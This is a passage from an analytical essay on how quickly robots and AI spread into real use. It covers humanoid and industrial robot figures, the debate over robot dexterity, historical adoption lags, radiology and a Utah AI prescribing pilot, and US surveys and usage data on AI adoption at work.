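A perfect shift is impressive, but a robot that completes one could still fail regularly. If failures are independent, a robot that fails on average once in 760 tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 2,283 in a row. Such a robot would stop the line about every two and a half hours. Ruling out regular failures takes weeks of operating data, which a factory that uses the robots every day could easily provide.

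Tesla has published much less about Optimus. In July 2026 the company said it was still installing its first production lines and would start production soon, well behind the dates Musk had given. It had not disclosed any robots built on those lines. According to Omdia, Tesla shipped at most a few hundred humanoids in 2025, so Optimus, despite its fame, contributes almost nothing to the growth in the totals.

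Humanoids are even further from working alone in homes. Chan describes a cleaning service in Beijing whose robot uses mechanical arms and hands to sort shoes, fold clothes and change rubbish bags. The service counts as a paid deployment, but the customer still needs the human cleaner who comes with the robot.

### Factory robots as a mature market

Industrial robots are mostly mechanical arms that weld, lift or assemble, and factories have used them for about sixty years. Their record shows how the use of a robot grows once it has proved useful. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, publishes annual figures. The table combines the latest, from its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, with earlier ones from Daily Guardian's *Global industrial robot use doubles in a decade* and The Robot Report's *IFR World Robotics report says 4M robots are operating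 in factories globally* (2024).

| Year | Installed that year | Operating at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 553,000 | 3.9 million |
| 2023 | Over 500,000 | 4.3 million |
| 2024 | 542,000 | 4.7 million |
| 2025 | Over 600,000 | 5 million |
| 2026 (forecast) | 655,000 | |
| 2029 (forecast) | 806,000 | |

The number of operating robots grew by 10% in 2023 and by 9% in each of the next two years. This is close to exponential growth with a doubling time of about eight years, and the total has more than doubled in the past seven years. Installations grew less steadily. They fell after peaking in 2022, and by 2025 they were only about 9% above that peak, an average growth of less than 3% a year.

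Like Waymo's cumulative mileage, the stock hides such swings. In 2025 factories installed about 600,000 robots and the stock rose by roughly 420,000, so they must have retired about 180,000. If factories kept installing and retiring robots at those rates, the stock would grow linearly, but its percentage growth would still be 8% in 2026 and nearly 6% in 2031. Three years of growth at 9% or 10% therefore cannot show that the growth is exponential. Annual installations more than doubled in the decade to 2024, which is better evidence.

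Recent growth also comes from one country. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 20% more than in 2024. Subtracting China from the world total leaves about 247,000 installations in both years. Installations rose by 12% in the United States but fell by 19% in Japan and 11% in the European Union, according to Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026).

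South Korea may show where industrial robot use levels off. It has 1,066 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, more than any other country, and its installations have stayed around 31,000 a year since 2019. The world average is 152 (IFR, 2026). If every country reached South Korea's level, the world would have seven times as many robots, which would take more than 20 years at the present rate. But South Korea makes unusually many cars and electronics, which robots are well suited to making, so other countries may level off lower. Cheaper and more capable robots could raise the limit everywhere.

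The IFR expects installations to grow by about 7% a year between 2026 and 2029, a rate that would double them in ten years. I-Connect007's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* gives the IFR's last forecast, for 2025, as 575,000 installations, which was a little low.

Sales of robots that work outside manufacturing are growing faster. Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before. At that rate, sales double about every three years. Of the robots sold in 2025, 117,000 were for transport and logistics, including the wheeled carriers that move goods around warehouses. Most of these machines attracted little attention because they look like carts, but professional service robots far outsold humanoids that year.

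### Whether today's humanoids can learn dexterity

The number of humanoids could grow much faster than the number of industrial robots did if one machine could take over any manual job without a redesigned workplace. Whether a humanoid can do that depends on its hands. *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (O'Brien, 2026) describes the hands of Agility's humanoid, Digit, as more like grippers or claws. They are good enough for handling totes, but not for most of what people do with their fingers.

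Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that the leading companies are collecting the wrong data. At the time, Figure and Tesla were planning to train their robots on videos of people doing manual tasks. Video records how hands move but not what they feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, and people also sense the forces in their muscles.

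He points to an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled, dropped matches and took about four times as long, although she could still see normally.

Companies that train robots on video hope to repeat the success of speech recognition, image labelling and language models, which learned from huge amounts of data. Brooks replies that engineers in all three fields already knew how to capture the information that matters. Telephone engineers, for example, knew which parts of a sound listeners need to understand speech. Nobody has an equivalent way to record, store and play back touch. He concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

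Brooks has a commercial interest in this debate because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment. Language models are also a precedent against his view, since many researchers, including Brooks, did not expect a system to become so capable from text alone. Figure is making a similar bet on video, arguing that a robot with a human-like body and viewpoint can transfer what people do directly to its own movements.

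The comparison with text is weak because video leaves out more of what the learner needs. People developed writing to carry meaning to an absent reader, so a text contains most of what its reader needs, but a video of someone lighting a match doesn't record the pressure that keeps the match from slipping. A robot might infer some of that pressure from how objects bend and slide, or learn it through practice. The numbed woman eventually lit her match, but she'd already had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips.

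Robot-learning researchers can also collect touch data directly. Brooks praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a person steers a robot hand's fingers by wearing a glove attached to it, while touch sensors on the robot hand record the contact. If such devices work well, his objection would apply to training on video alone and not to humanoids in general. He thinks this research is promising but has not yet come close to real dexterity.

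The results from 2026 show progress on single tasks. Nexithon Technologies cites a Xinhua report that Aitu's sewing robots separate pieces of fabric with 97% success and have an estimated payback period of 18 months. Separating fabric is harder than moving totes because fabric is soft and changes shape. Counterpoint expects new models that predict the consequences of a robot's actions to help with unfamiliar tasks too, but it gives no success rates.

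None of these results settles the dispute, because Brooks accepts that a robot can learn one task well but argues that the skill does not carry over to others. His colleague, the roboticist Benjie Holson, has proposed fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. If one robot with one pair of hands quickly learned most of them in homes it had never seen, Brooks would be wrong about the timetable. Customers seem to agree with Brooks that robot hands are the bottleneck. *Better robot hands, not Olympic-level humanoids, are what businesses really need* (Brady, 2026) reports that view from GXO's Kelleher.

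### Ranking the measures

Shipments are the weakest evidence of useful work, though they show how fast factories can build robots. Installations are better evidence because someone has set the robot up at a workplace, but it can still stand idle.

Hours worked rank higher, especially alongside the number of items handled and the number of times people had to help. Figure's record at BMW is more informative than a shipment total a thousand times larger. Hours can still mislead if the robot is slow, so the cost of each task is a better measure:

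cost per task = (r + m × w) / n

Here r is the robot's full cost per hour, m is the hours of human help it needs per hour of work, w is the hourly cost of human labour, and n is the number of tasks the robot completes per hour.

Kelleher thinks humanoids need to cost $15 to $20 an hour in total to earn a return, and expects them to reach that within two years, according to FreightWaves' *AI Data Center Demand to TRIPLE by 2030*. Suppose a worker costs $25 an hour and moves 100 totes in that time, so each tote costs 25 cents to move. Suppose also that a robot costs $20 an hour and 2% of its totes need two minutes of human attention.

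| Robot's speed and human help | Cost per tote |
|---|---|
| 80 totes an hour, help only after errors | 27 cents |
| 96 totes an hour, help only after errors | 22.5 cents |
| 96 totes an hour, one attendant for every five robots | 26 cents |

The robot is cheaper than the worker only in the middle case. Small differences in how fast it works or how much supervision it needs can therefore determine whether a customer buys a few robots or hundreds, so shipments could jump after a modest improvement. Humanoids also have to compete with ordinary machines. The Robot Report lists cycle time, energy use and maintenance cost among the standards they must match, and a conveyor or a fixed arm will often do better on all three.

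Companies rarely publish their cost per task, so unsubsidised repeat orders are the best public measure. A customer that has run the robots for a year knows what they cost and how often they fail, and a large second order at full price shows that it found them worthwhile. Such orders arrive late, so they will miss the early stages of any rapid improvement. GXO's expansion with Digit comes closest so far, but it does not fully qualify because of Kelleher's own account of the returns. A stronger sign would be an order for hundreds more robots from a warehouse company that has already recovered the cost of its first ones and has no stake in the maker.

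## How long laboratory results take to reach routine use

Brooks allows decades between a laboratory success and widespread use, while Amodei expects AI to spread within a few years. Past technologies offer some evidence about which estimate is more realistic, but the answer depends heavily on how one measures the delay.

### Measuring a lag

To measure the lag between a benchmark result and routine use, researchers need a starting event and a threshold of use. They might start with the first system to match professionals on a published test, and stop when half of the professionals in a country use such a system every week. They should choose both before they look at the dates. Otherwise they can pick a starting event that gives the lag they expect, such as the first crude prototype for a long lag or the commercial launch for a short one. For driverless taxis, the lag was 36 years or 16,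 depending on the starting event.

Researchers also have to count the technologies that have not reached routine use. Suppose ten systems passed a test 20 years ago. Five came into routine use after an average of eight years, and the other five still haven't. On this record, a new system has only an even chance of being in routine use within 20 years, which the eight-year average doesn't show.

Leaving out unfinished cases can also create a false trend. Suppose lags have never changed and are equally likely to be any whole number of years from 1 to 40. Technologies invented at least 40 years ago would all be in use by now, with an average lag of 20.5 years. Of those invented ten years ago, only the ones with lags of ten years or less would be in use, and their average would be 5.5 years. Comparing the two averages would suggest that lags had fallen by nearly three-quarters. It would be fairer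 to compare the share of each generation that reached the threshold within ten years.

### Adoption lags across countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimated how long after their invention 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, took to reach 166 countries. The average lag was 47 years and the median was 35. The published version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) put the average at 45 years.

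They inferred when a technology arrived in a country from how its use grew afterwards. In their model, use grows quickly at first and then settles to a steadier pace, so a country where growth is still slowing sharply must have started recently. Leaving out the terms for national income, the logarithm of use in year t is

a + b × t + c × ln(t − v − D)

Here v is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. Comin and Hobijn estimated b and c from American data, then looked for the a and D that best fit every other country. For nearly a third of the 1,278 country-technology pairs, this method put the technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention, and Comin and Hobijn discarded those results.

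D marks when a country starts to use a technology, which can be long before most people or firms there use it. The 47-year average also combines rich and poor countries. By these estimates, the United States adopted steam and motor ships after about 25 years, but half of the countries took about a century. The average is therefore a poor guide to how soon a new technology will reach American or European companies.

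For each decade later that a technology was invented, countries took 4.3 fewer years on average to adopt it. Adoption lags shrank at about the same rate before and after 1950, so they were already shrinking long before the digital revolution.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), an update from the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers 31 technologies, including mobile networks and green energy, in 139 countries. The average lag was 41 years.

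### Why factories gained late from electric motors

The economic historian Paul David used electric motors to argue that a technology can arrive decades before it does much good, a point he repeated in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881. At the end of the 1880s, electric motors still supplied less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing. Their share reached about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, but did not pass 50% until around 1920.

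*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories switched to electric motors. Before the switch, a steam engine or water wheel turned a long metal shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. When factory owners first bought large electric motors, they mostly used them to turn the same shafts. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, and eventually each machine got its own motor.

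That last step brought the largest gains because it let owners redesign the factory. Without heavy shafts overhead, they could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also alter one department without stopping the others. According to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003), most owners waited because it did not pay to replace old plants that still worked. Electricity from the regional utilities also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914.

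Devine dates the first factory use of an electric motor to about 1883, some 36 years before the large productivity gains began. In the three decades before 1919, manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew by more than 5% a year on the same measure, and the improvement reached 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

David and Wright credit changes in the labour market as well as motors. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave employers a reason to hire more carefully and keep experienced workers.

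David warns against using the history of the electric motor to predict the timing of later technologies, since similar curves may be a coincidence. His explanation of why the motor took so long to spread is more useful than the number of years it took. Replacing a steam engine with a motor saved some fuel, but the main benefit came from reorganising production. If AI is similar, companies that redesign their work around it will gain much more than those that add it to existing procedures, but the redesign will take longer than buying the technology.

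### Radiology since 2016

AI should be easier to adopt in radiology than in factories, since the images are already digital and a hospital can run new software without a new building. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as calling it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

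The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, distinguishes the prediction, which was about capability, from the advice, which made sense only if hospitals would also stop needing radiologists.

Hinton was extrapolating from deep learning's success with images in general. A year later, researchers released CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that it detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Companies have since released models that beat radiologists in benchmark tests on hundreds of diseases.

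The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 1,614 entries on its list of authorised AI devices on 4 September 2026, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. About three-quarters of the devices authorised by the end of 2025 were for radiology. But most devices reach the market by a route for products similar to existing ones (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Makers or users had checked only three devices for effects on patient outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

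Use is harder to measure than approvals. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all in their practice. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun piloting or deploying AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

The lag depends on what counts as routine use. About half of radiologists were using some kind of AI about seven years after CheXNet appeared in 2017. If the standard is that AI routinely reads scans without a radiologist, the lag is at least nine years and still growing. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that the company Vara won European certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal breast-screening exams on its own. The certificate permits this use in 32 countries but does not show how many clinics will adopt it.

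Some of the delay comes from the models' limitations. Their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points outside the hospital where developers trained them. Most detect a single finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens to cover a day's work. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

Other causes of delay would remain even if the models were perfect. The FDA requires much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor, and many malpractice insurers don't cover its diagnoses. According to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says AI could already replace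 a great many radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him but disputes the claim. If Katz is right, changing the rules could quickly end much of the delay.

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Residency programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, and employment is officially projected to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

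These figures refute the idea that hospitals would soon stop needing radiologists, but they are weak evidence about how well AI reads scans. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI had done all of that work instantly, each radiologist could have handled about 1.56 times as many cases (1/0.64). Demand for scans could grow by as much. The number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, as American hospitals replaced film with digital images. The many radiologists who now work remotely and rarely see patients probably spend more than 36% of their time interpreting images, so their jobs may be more exposed to automation.

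The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that Hinton has since said he focused too narrowly on image analysis and was wrong about the speed but right about the direction. He now expects AI to make radiologists more efficient and accurate.

A short lag is good news only if the technology also works in ordinary practice. Computer-aided detection for mammograms, an older kind of software, spread widely without doing much good. The FDA approved it in 1998, after trials in which radiologists did better with it than without it. Medicare began paying extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010, only 12 years after approval, radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. But in a study of 43 clinics, the seven that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

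### Loosening supervision in Utah

Regulators can let a system into use gradually instead of waiting for complete evidence. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot that began on 5 October, in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list of topical products without a doctor's visit. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on checks only a weekly sample.

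The schedule depends on the number of patients, so a popular service could pass through the stages in weeks. The stages are more likely to catch common errors than rare ones. If the system made a serious mistake with 1% of patients, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none among the first 100, but less than a 1% chance of seeing none among the first 500. If it made a serious mistake with 0.1% of patients, the chance of seeing none among the first 500 would be about 61%.

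That may be acceptable for acne creams. For drugs that can kill, a regulator might want to know that serious errors affect fewer than one patient in 10,000. To be 95% confident of that, it would need about 30,000 cases without a serious error. Even an excellent system would need time to build up that record.

### "AI as Normal Technology" and the replies to it

Such calculations support the argument in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* that people adopt new AI methods more slowly than researchers invent them, and most slowly where errors are dangerous. On this account, a better model does not necessarily make organisations change how they work any faster.

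Uptake can be fast where errors do little harm and one company controls the whole process. Mousa notes that machines make 94% of content-moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. A platform can restore a wrongly deleted post, and it doesn't need an insurer's permission to try a new model.

Critics reply that AI is software and needs no new factories. This removes a real cause of the delay in electrification, since a company can try a chatbot without waiting for its building to wear out. But radiology did not need new buildings either, and computers spread about as fast as motors on one of David's measures. Computers' share of the services that American businesses got from their equipment grew by about 26% a year from 1979 to 1997, though David extrapolated the last few years. The share of factory power from motors that drove machines directly or in groups grew at almost the same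 rate from 1899 to 1914. Those computers were hardware that companies had to buy, so today's AI services could still spread faster.

AI may also spread faster than earlier technologies because it can help install itself. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI agent can connect a new program to a hospital's records, test it on local scans and write instructions for the staff. But as with faster coding, the steps that do not speed up limit the gain. These include negotiating with insurers, winning people's trust and gathering evidence for regulators. AI can prepare the documents, but a study that needs 30,000 patients still has to wait for them to arrive.

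### Whether recent lags are really shorter

Critics also say that history is a poor guide because recent technologies have spread much faster than old ones. The averages from Fink and colleagues seem at first to support this claim.

| Technology | Counted from | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
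| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Over the two centuries, the lag fell by about 1.1% with each later year of invention, which halves it about every 62 years. For technologies invented after 1990, Fink and colleagues found that it fell by 5.7% a year, which halves it every 12 years.

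The faster decline is based on only three technologies: 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. Fink and colleagues measured their spread by how many people live within range of a signal, not how many use it. They counted the lags for these networks from commercial launches in Finland, Japan and Norway, but for solar power they started with a silicon cell at Bell Labs in 1954, decades before it was cheap enough for most uses. Counting 4G from a laboratory date would have given a longer lag.

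Their sample also has the biases described earlier. It includes only technologies that both rich and poor countries widely adopted, so it leaves out failures. The data end in 2023, so they cannot show a lag of more than 14 years for 4G.

The three technologies dated to 1973 make a better comparison, because they had the same amount of time to spread. Personal computers and mobile phones took 14 years on average, and electric cars took 37. The difference would be larger if the count for electric cars began with the models sold around 1900. Across the whole study, differences between technologies account for about 58% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for about 28%.

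The long decline is still good evidence that new technologies reach countries sooner than they used to. Extending the trend to something invented in 2022 gives a lag of about eight years. Chatbots have spread much faster than that, since a company can offer one in most countries within months. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. Robots may be more like electric cars, because someone has to build, deliver and repair each one.

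But these lags only measure the time until a country starts using a technology. By that measure, electric motors had already arrived when factories bought them in the 1880s. Fink and colleagues found that, for inventions before 1990, the gap between rich and poor countries in arrival times narrowed while the gap in how intensively they used a technology widened. Faster arrival therefore does not guarantee faster progress towards routine use.

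Researchers could test whether AI is shortening that later stage by comparing successive products in the same profession. In radiology, they could take every model that matched radiologists on a published test between 2016 and 2020, and count how many were in weekly use at half of all hospitals within five years of the test and how many were not. They could then do the same for models that matched radiologists between 2021 and 2025, though they could not complete that count until the end of 2030.

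## Surveys and usage logs of AI adoption

Adoption curves show how far the use of a technology spreads after it first arrives in a country. They cannot stay exponential for long, even if the technology keeps improving, because the share of users cannot exceed 100%. If 5% of firms use a product and that share doubles every year, it reaches 80% after four years and would pass 100% about four months later.

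### Why adoption tends to follow an S-curve

Economists have fitted logistic curves to adoption since Zvi Griliches's *Hybrid Corn* (1957), a study of how American farmers switched to a more productive kind of seed. For each region, Griliches estimated when adoption took off, how fast it rose, and the share of corn land at which it levelled off. Iowa's farmers went from 10% to 90% hybrid seed in about four years in the 1930s, while Alabama's did not reach 10% until the late 1940s. Profit explained much of the difference, because seed companies first bred hybrids for regions where they could sell the most, and farmers switched faster where the new seed raised their profits more.

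The marketing researcher Frank Bass offered another explanation of the S-shape in 1969. In his model, some people adopt a product independently, for example after seeing an advertisement, and others imitate those who already have it. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far, then

dF/dt = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

Here p measures independent adoption and q measures imitation. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.4 per year, F is about 9% after two years, 24% after four, 46% after six and 68% after eight. Adoption is fastest around year six. It then slows because fewer people are left to adopt, even though there are more users to imitate.

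If p is zero, the formula gives a logistic curve. If p is larger than q, adoption is fastest on the first day and slows afterward. Heavy press coverage and a free product both raise p, so rapid uptake at launch is a poor predictor of how fast use will spread later. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes a jump in business adoption in the months after ChatGPT's launch and a steady rise since.

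### Six measures of adoption

The U.S. Census Bureau asks firms about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. About 20,000 firms answer each time, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a firm had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use in "any of its business functions". *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that 19.8% of firms were using AI in early May, and TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter as a whole.

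The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey 5,000 to 6,000 adults aged 18 to 64 every quarter and ask those with jobs, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* presents their results. The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their role, with answers ranging from daily to never (EMARKETER, *Frequency of AI Use Among US Employees, Q2 2023-Q3 2025*, 2025). Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce as daily adoption hits record* (2026) reports Gallup's February 2026 result.

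Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, measures AI adoption from the payment records of more than 85,000 American businesses. It counts a business as an adopter in any month in which it pays for an AI product. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives the October figure. The highest estimates come from surveys in which people answer for their organisations. Allen reports a survey of American executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes one of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries by the consulting firm McKinsey.

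| Survey or dataset | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | Just over 21%, second quarter of 2026 |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 40.5%, August 2026 |
| Gallup | Employees who use AI in their role | 50%, February 2026 |
| Ramp | Ramp's business customers that pay for AI | 56.8%, October 2026 |
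| Atlanta Fed | Workers whose employer uses AI | 78%, November 2025 |
| McKinsey | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90%, mid-2026 |

### Why the levels differ

Estimates of AI adoption differ even for the same month. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) compares its own March estimate of 50.4% with a government estimate of 18.9%.

Estimates of AI adoption differ partly because some measure the share of firms and others the share of workers. Suppose 99 firms have five employees each and one firm has 600. If only the large firm uses AI, then 1% of firms use it, but 55% of workers have an employer that does. If a tenth of the large firm's staff use it, between 5% and 6% of all workers do. American employment is also concentrated in large firms. Those with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers.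 *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that the bureau's estimate of the share of firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

The wording of the question matters about as much. Under the old wording, the Census Bureau's figure rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a level just under 10%. Under the new wording, it was about 18% at the end of 2025. The jump between the two wordings was largest in manufacturing, where the share rose to about 2.6 times its earlier level. A factory that used a chatbot only for emails could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Some firms may still leave out minor uses when answering the new question, whereas Ramp counts a business that buys a single cheap subscription.

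Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of American businesses. The table compares its September 2026 figures with two surveys from late 2025.

| Sector | Firms, Census Bureau | Workers, Bick, Blandin and Deming | Businesses, Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% | 80% |
| Finance and insurance | 30% | 63% | 74% |
| Accommodation and food | 8% | 21% | 33% |

All three sources rank the sectors in the same order, which suggests that they measure something real. But Ramp's figures are two to four times the Census Bureau's within each sector, and nine months of growth cannot explain a gap that large. Ramp's customers manage their spending with new financial software, so they are probably also quicker to buy AI. Ramp's method also misses free tools and employees' personal accounts, which biases its figures downward.

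The Census Bureau's figure is therefore the best estimate of how many firms use AI, and the worker surveys are better for estimating how many people use it. None of the figures measures how much of the work AI does.

### Whether adoption is speeding up

Comparing levels across these sources is risky, but each source can be compared with its own past. According to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, the share of workers using generative AI rose from 31.0% in November 2024 to 45.2% in May 2026, or about 2.4 percentage points a quarter, with no lasting acceleration. The share then fell to 40.5% in August.

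If about 4,000 workers answered each time, chance alone would rarely move the result of a simple random sample by more than about two points. The fall of nearly five points could reflect a change in who answered, or some workers may really have stopped. Summer holidays are a less likely cause, because there was no such dip in August 2025. Use for any purpose barely changed, from 61.8% in May to 60.8% in August, but its growth slowed from 9.9 points in the year to August 2025 to 6.3 points the following year.

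Adoption never falls in a logistic curve or the Bass model, so it will take another few quarters of data to tell a real decline from a measurement error. Those data could also help show the ceiling on adoption. A logistic curve through the November 2024 and May 2026 figures predicts about 58% in August 2027 if the ceiling is 100%, and 49% if it is 50%. Both versions predicted at least 46% for August 2026, which was higher than the reported figure.

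Payment data show steadier growth, with pauses. Ramp's adoption rate rose 12.1 percentage points in the year to September 2026, or about a point a month, and another point in October. Mousicos (2025), in *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off*, reported an apparent plateau in June 2025, and Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* described another that November. Growth resumed within months both times, so neither pause was the ceiling.

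The Census Bureau's estimate of the share of firms using AI rose by about three percentage points between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. That brought it close to the share that had expected to be using AI by then, which was just over 20%. Growth up to early May came from firms with at least 20 employees, while the change among smaller firms was not statistically significant.

None of these shares is now growing exponentially. Each has grown by a roughly constant amount per year, which is consistent with the middle of an S-curve, but a straight line fits just as well over so short a period.

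The amount of text that AI models process is growing much faster than adoption rates, which cannot exceed 100%. AI companies measure this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Among firms that use Ramp's tool for tracking tokens, the volume rose 37% in the four weeks to late October, a rate that would double it in about nine weeks. One month is too short to establish a trend. Tokens are also a poor measure of work, because an agent can use many more of them than a chatbot to answer the same question, and falling prices encourage people to use them less carefully.

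### How much people use it

In August, 40.5% of workers used generative AI, but the time they spent using it made up only 5.3% of all workers' hours. If users and non-users work equally long weeks, the average user spent about 13% of their work time using AI, or five hours in a 40-hour week. By users' own estimates, AI saved time equal to 2.1% of all workers' hours, or about two hours a week per user. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports a separate household survey in which searching for information was the most common use, at 37%, followed by writing and generating ideas.

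Total time saved has grown, mostly because more people use AI. According to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the total rose from 1.6% of work hours in early 2025 to 2.2% a year later, an increase of about a third. The number of users also rose by about a third, so the saving per user stayed at about 5% of working time while the models improved greatly.

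New users may use AI less than experienced users, which would hide a growing benefit among the experienced. Workers also made these estimates themselves, and such estimates were badly wrong in METR's first trial. Still, the figures give no sign that better models had made AI much more useful to the average user by early 2026.

Adoption also varies among people with similar jobs. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that the share of workers using generative AI was at least 20% in 80% of occupations and for 40% of job tasks, but below 50% in most of these occupations and tasks. They call current adoption "widespread but shallow".

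Spending is far more uneven. Among the businesses on Ramp that pay for AI, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee in October, while the median among the top 1% was about $10,200. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, which may be an early sign that heavy use is spreading beyond software.

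In *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, Ramp said it was shifting its attention to spending because the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". Ramp's own index is still well below 100%, and at a gain of one percentage point a month, it would take another three and a half years to get there.

### Tasks handed over entirely

Surveys provide little evidence on whether people delegate whole tasks to AI or use it for help along the way, but AI companies can study this in their records of conversations. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) used Claude to sort samples of Claude conversations by task and by how people worked with the model. The share of "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a complete task with little further discussion, rose from 27% in late 2024 to 39% in August 2025.

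Anthropic had also changed the model that did the sorting. When Appel and colleagues repeated the analysis with the older model, the rise was smaller but still substantial. They could not tell whether the rise came from better models, users' growing confidence or a change in who was using Claude. Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, 77% of use was automation, compared with about half in the chat product. Automation includes tasks in which people give the model feedback as well as directive use, so the figure does not mean that 77% of the work ran without people.

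A company's logs cover only its own customers, and Claude is especially popular with programmers. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to public ChatGPT conversations from people who had received free access. The researchers matched about 790,000 work-related chats to a government list of job tasks. Only 0.4% of occupations showed AI use in at least three-quarters of their tasks, compared with 4% in an earlier Anthropic study. Arts occupations had the greatest weight in this index, rather than computing occupations as in Anthropic's.

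The two studies also used different matching methods and different thresholds for counting a task, so differences between customers explain only part of the tenfold gap. The results agreed more closely on broad activities. All but one of the most common work activities in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT appeared in Somerstep and colleagues' top ten.

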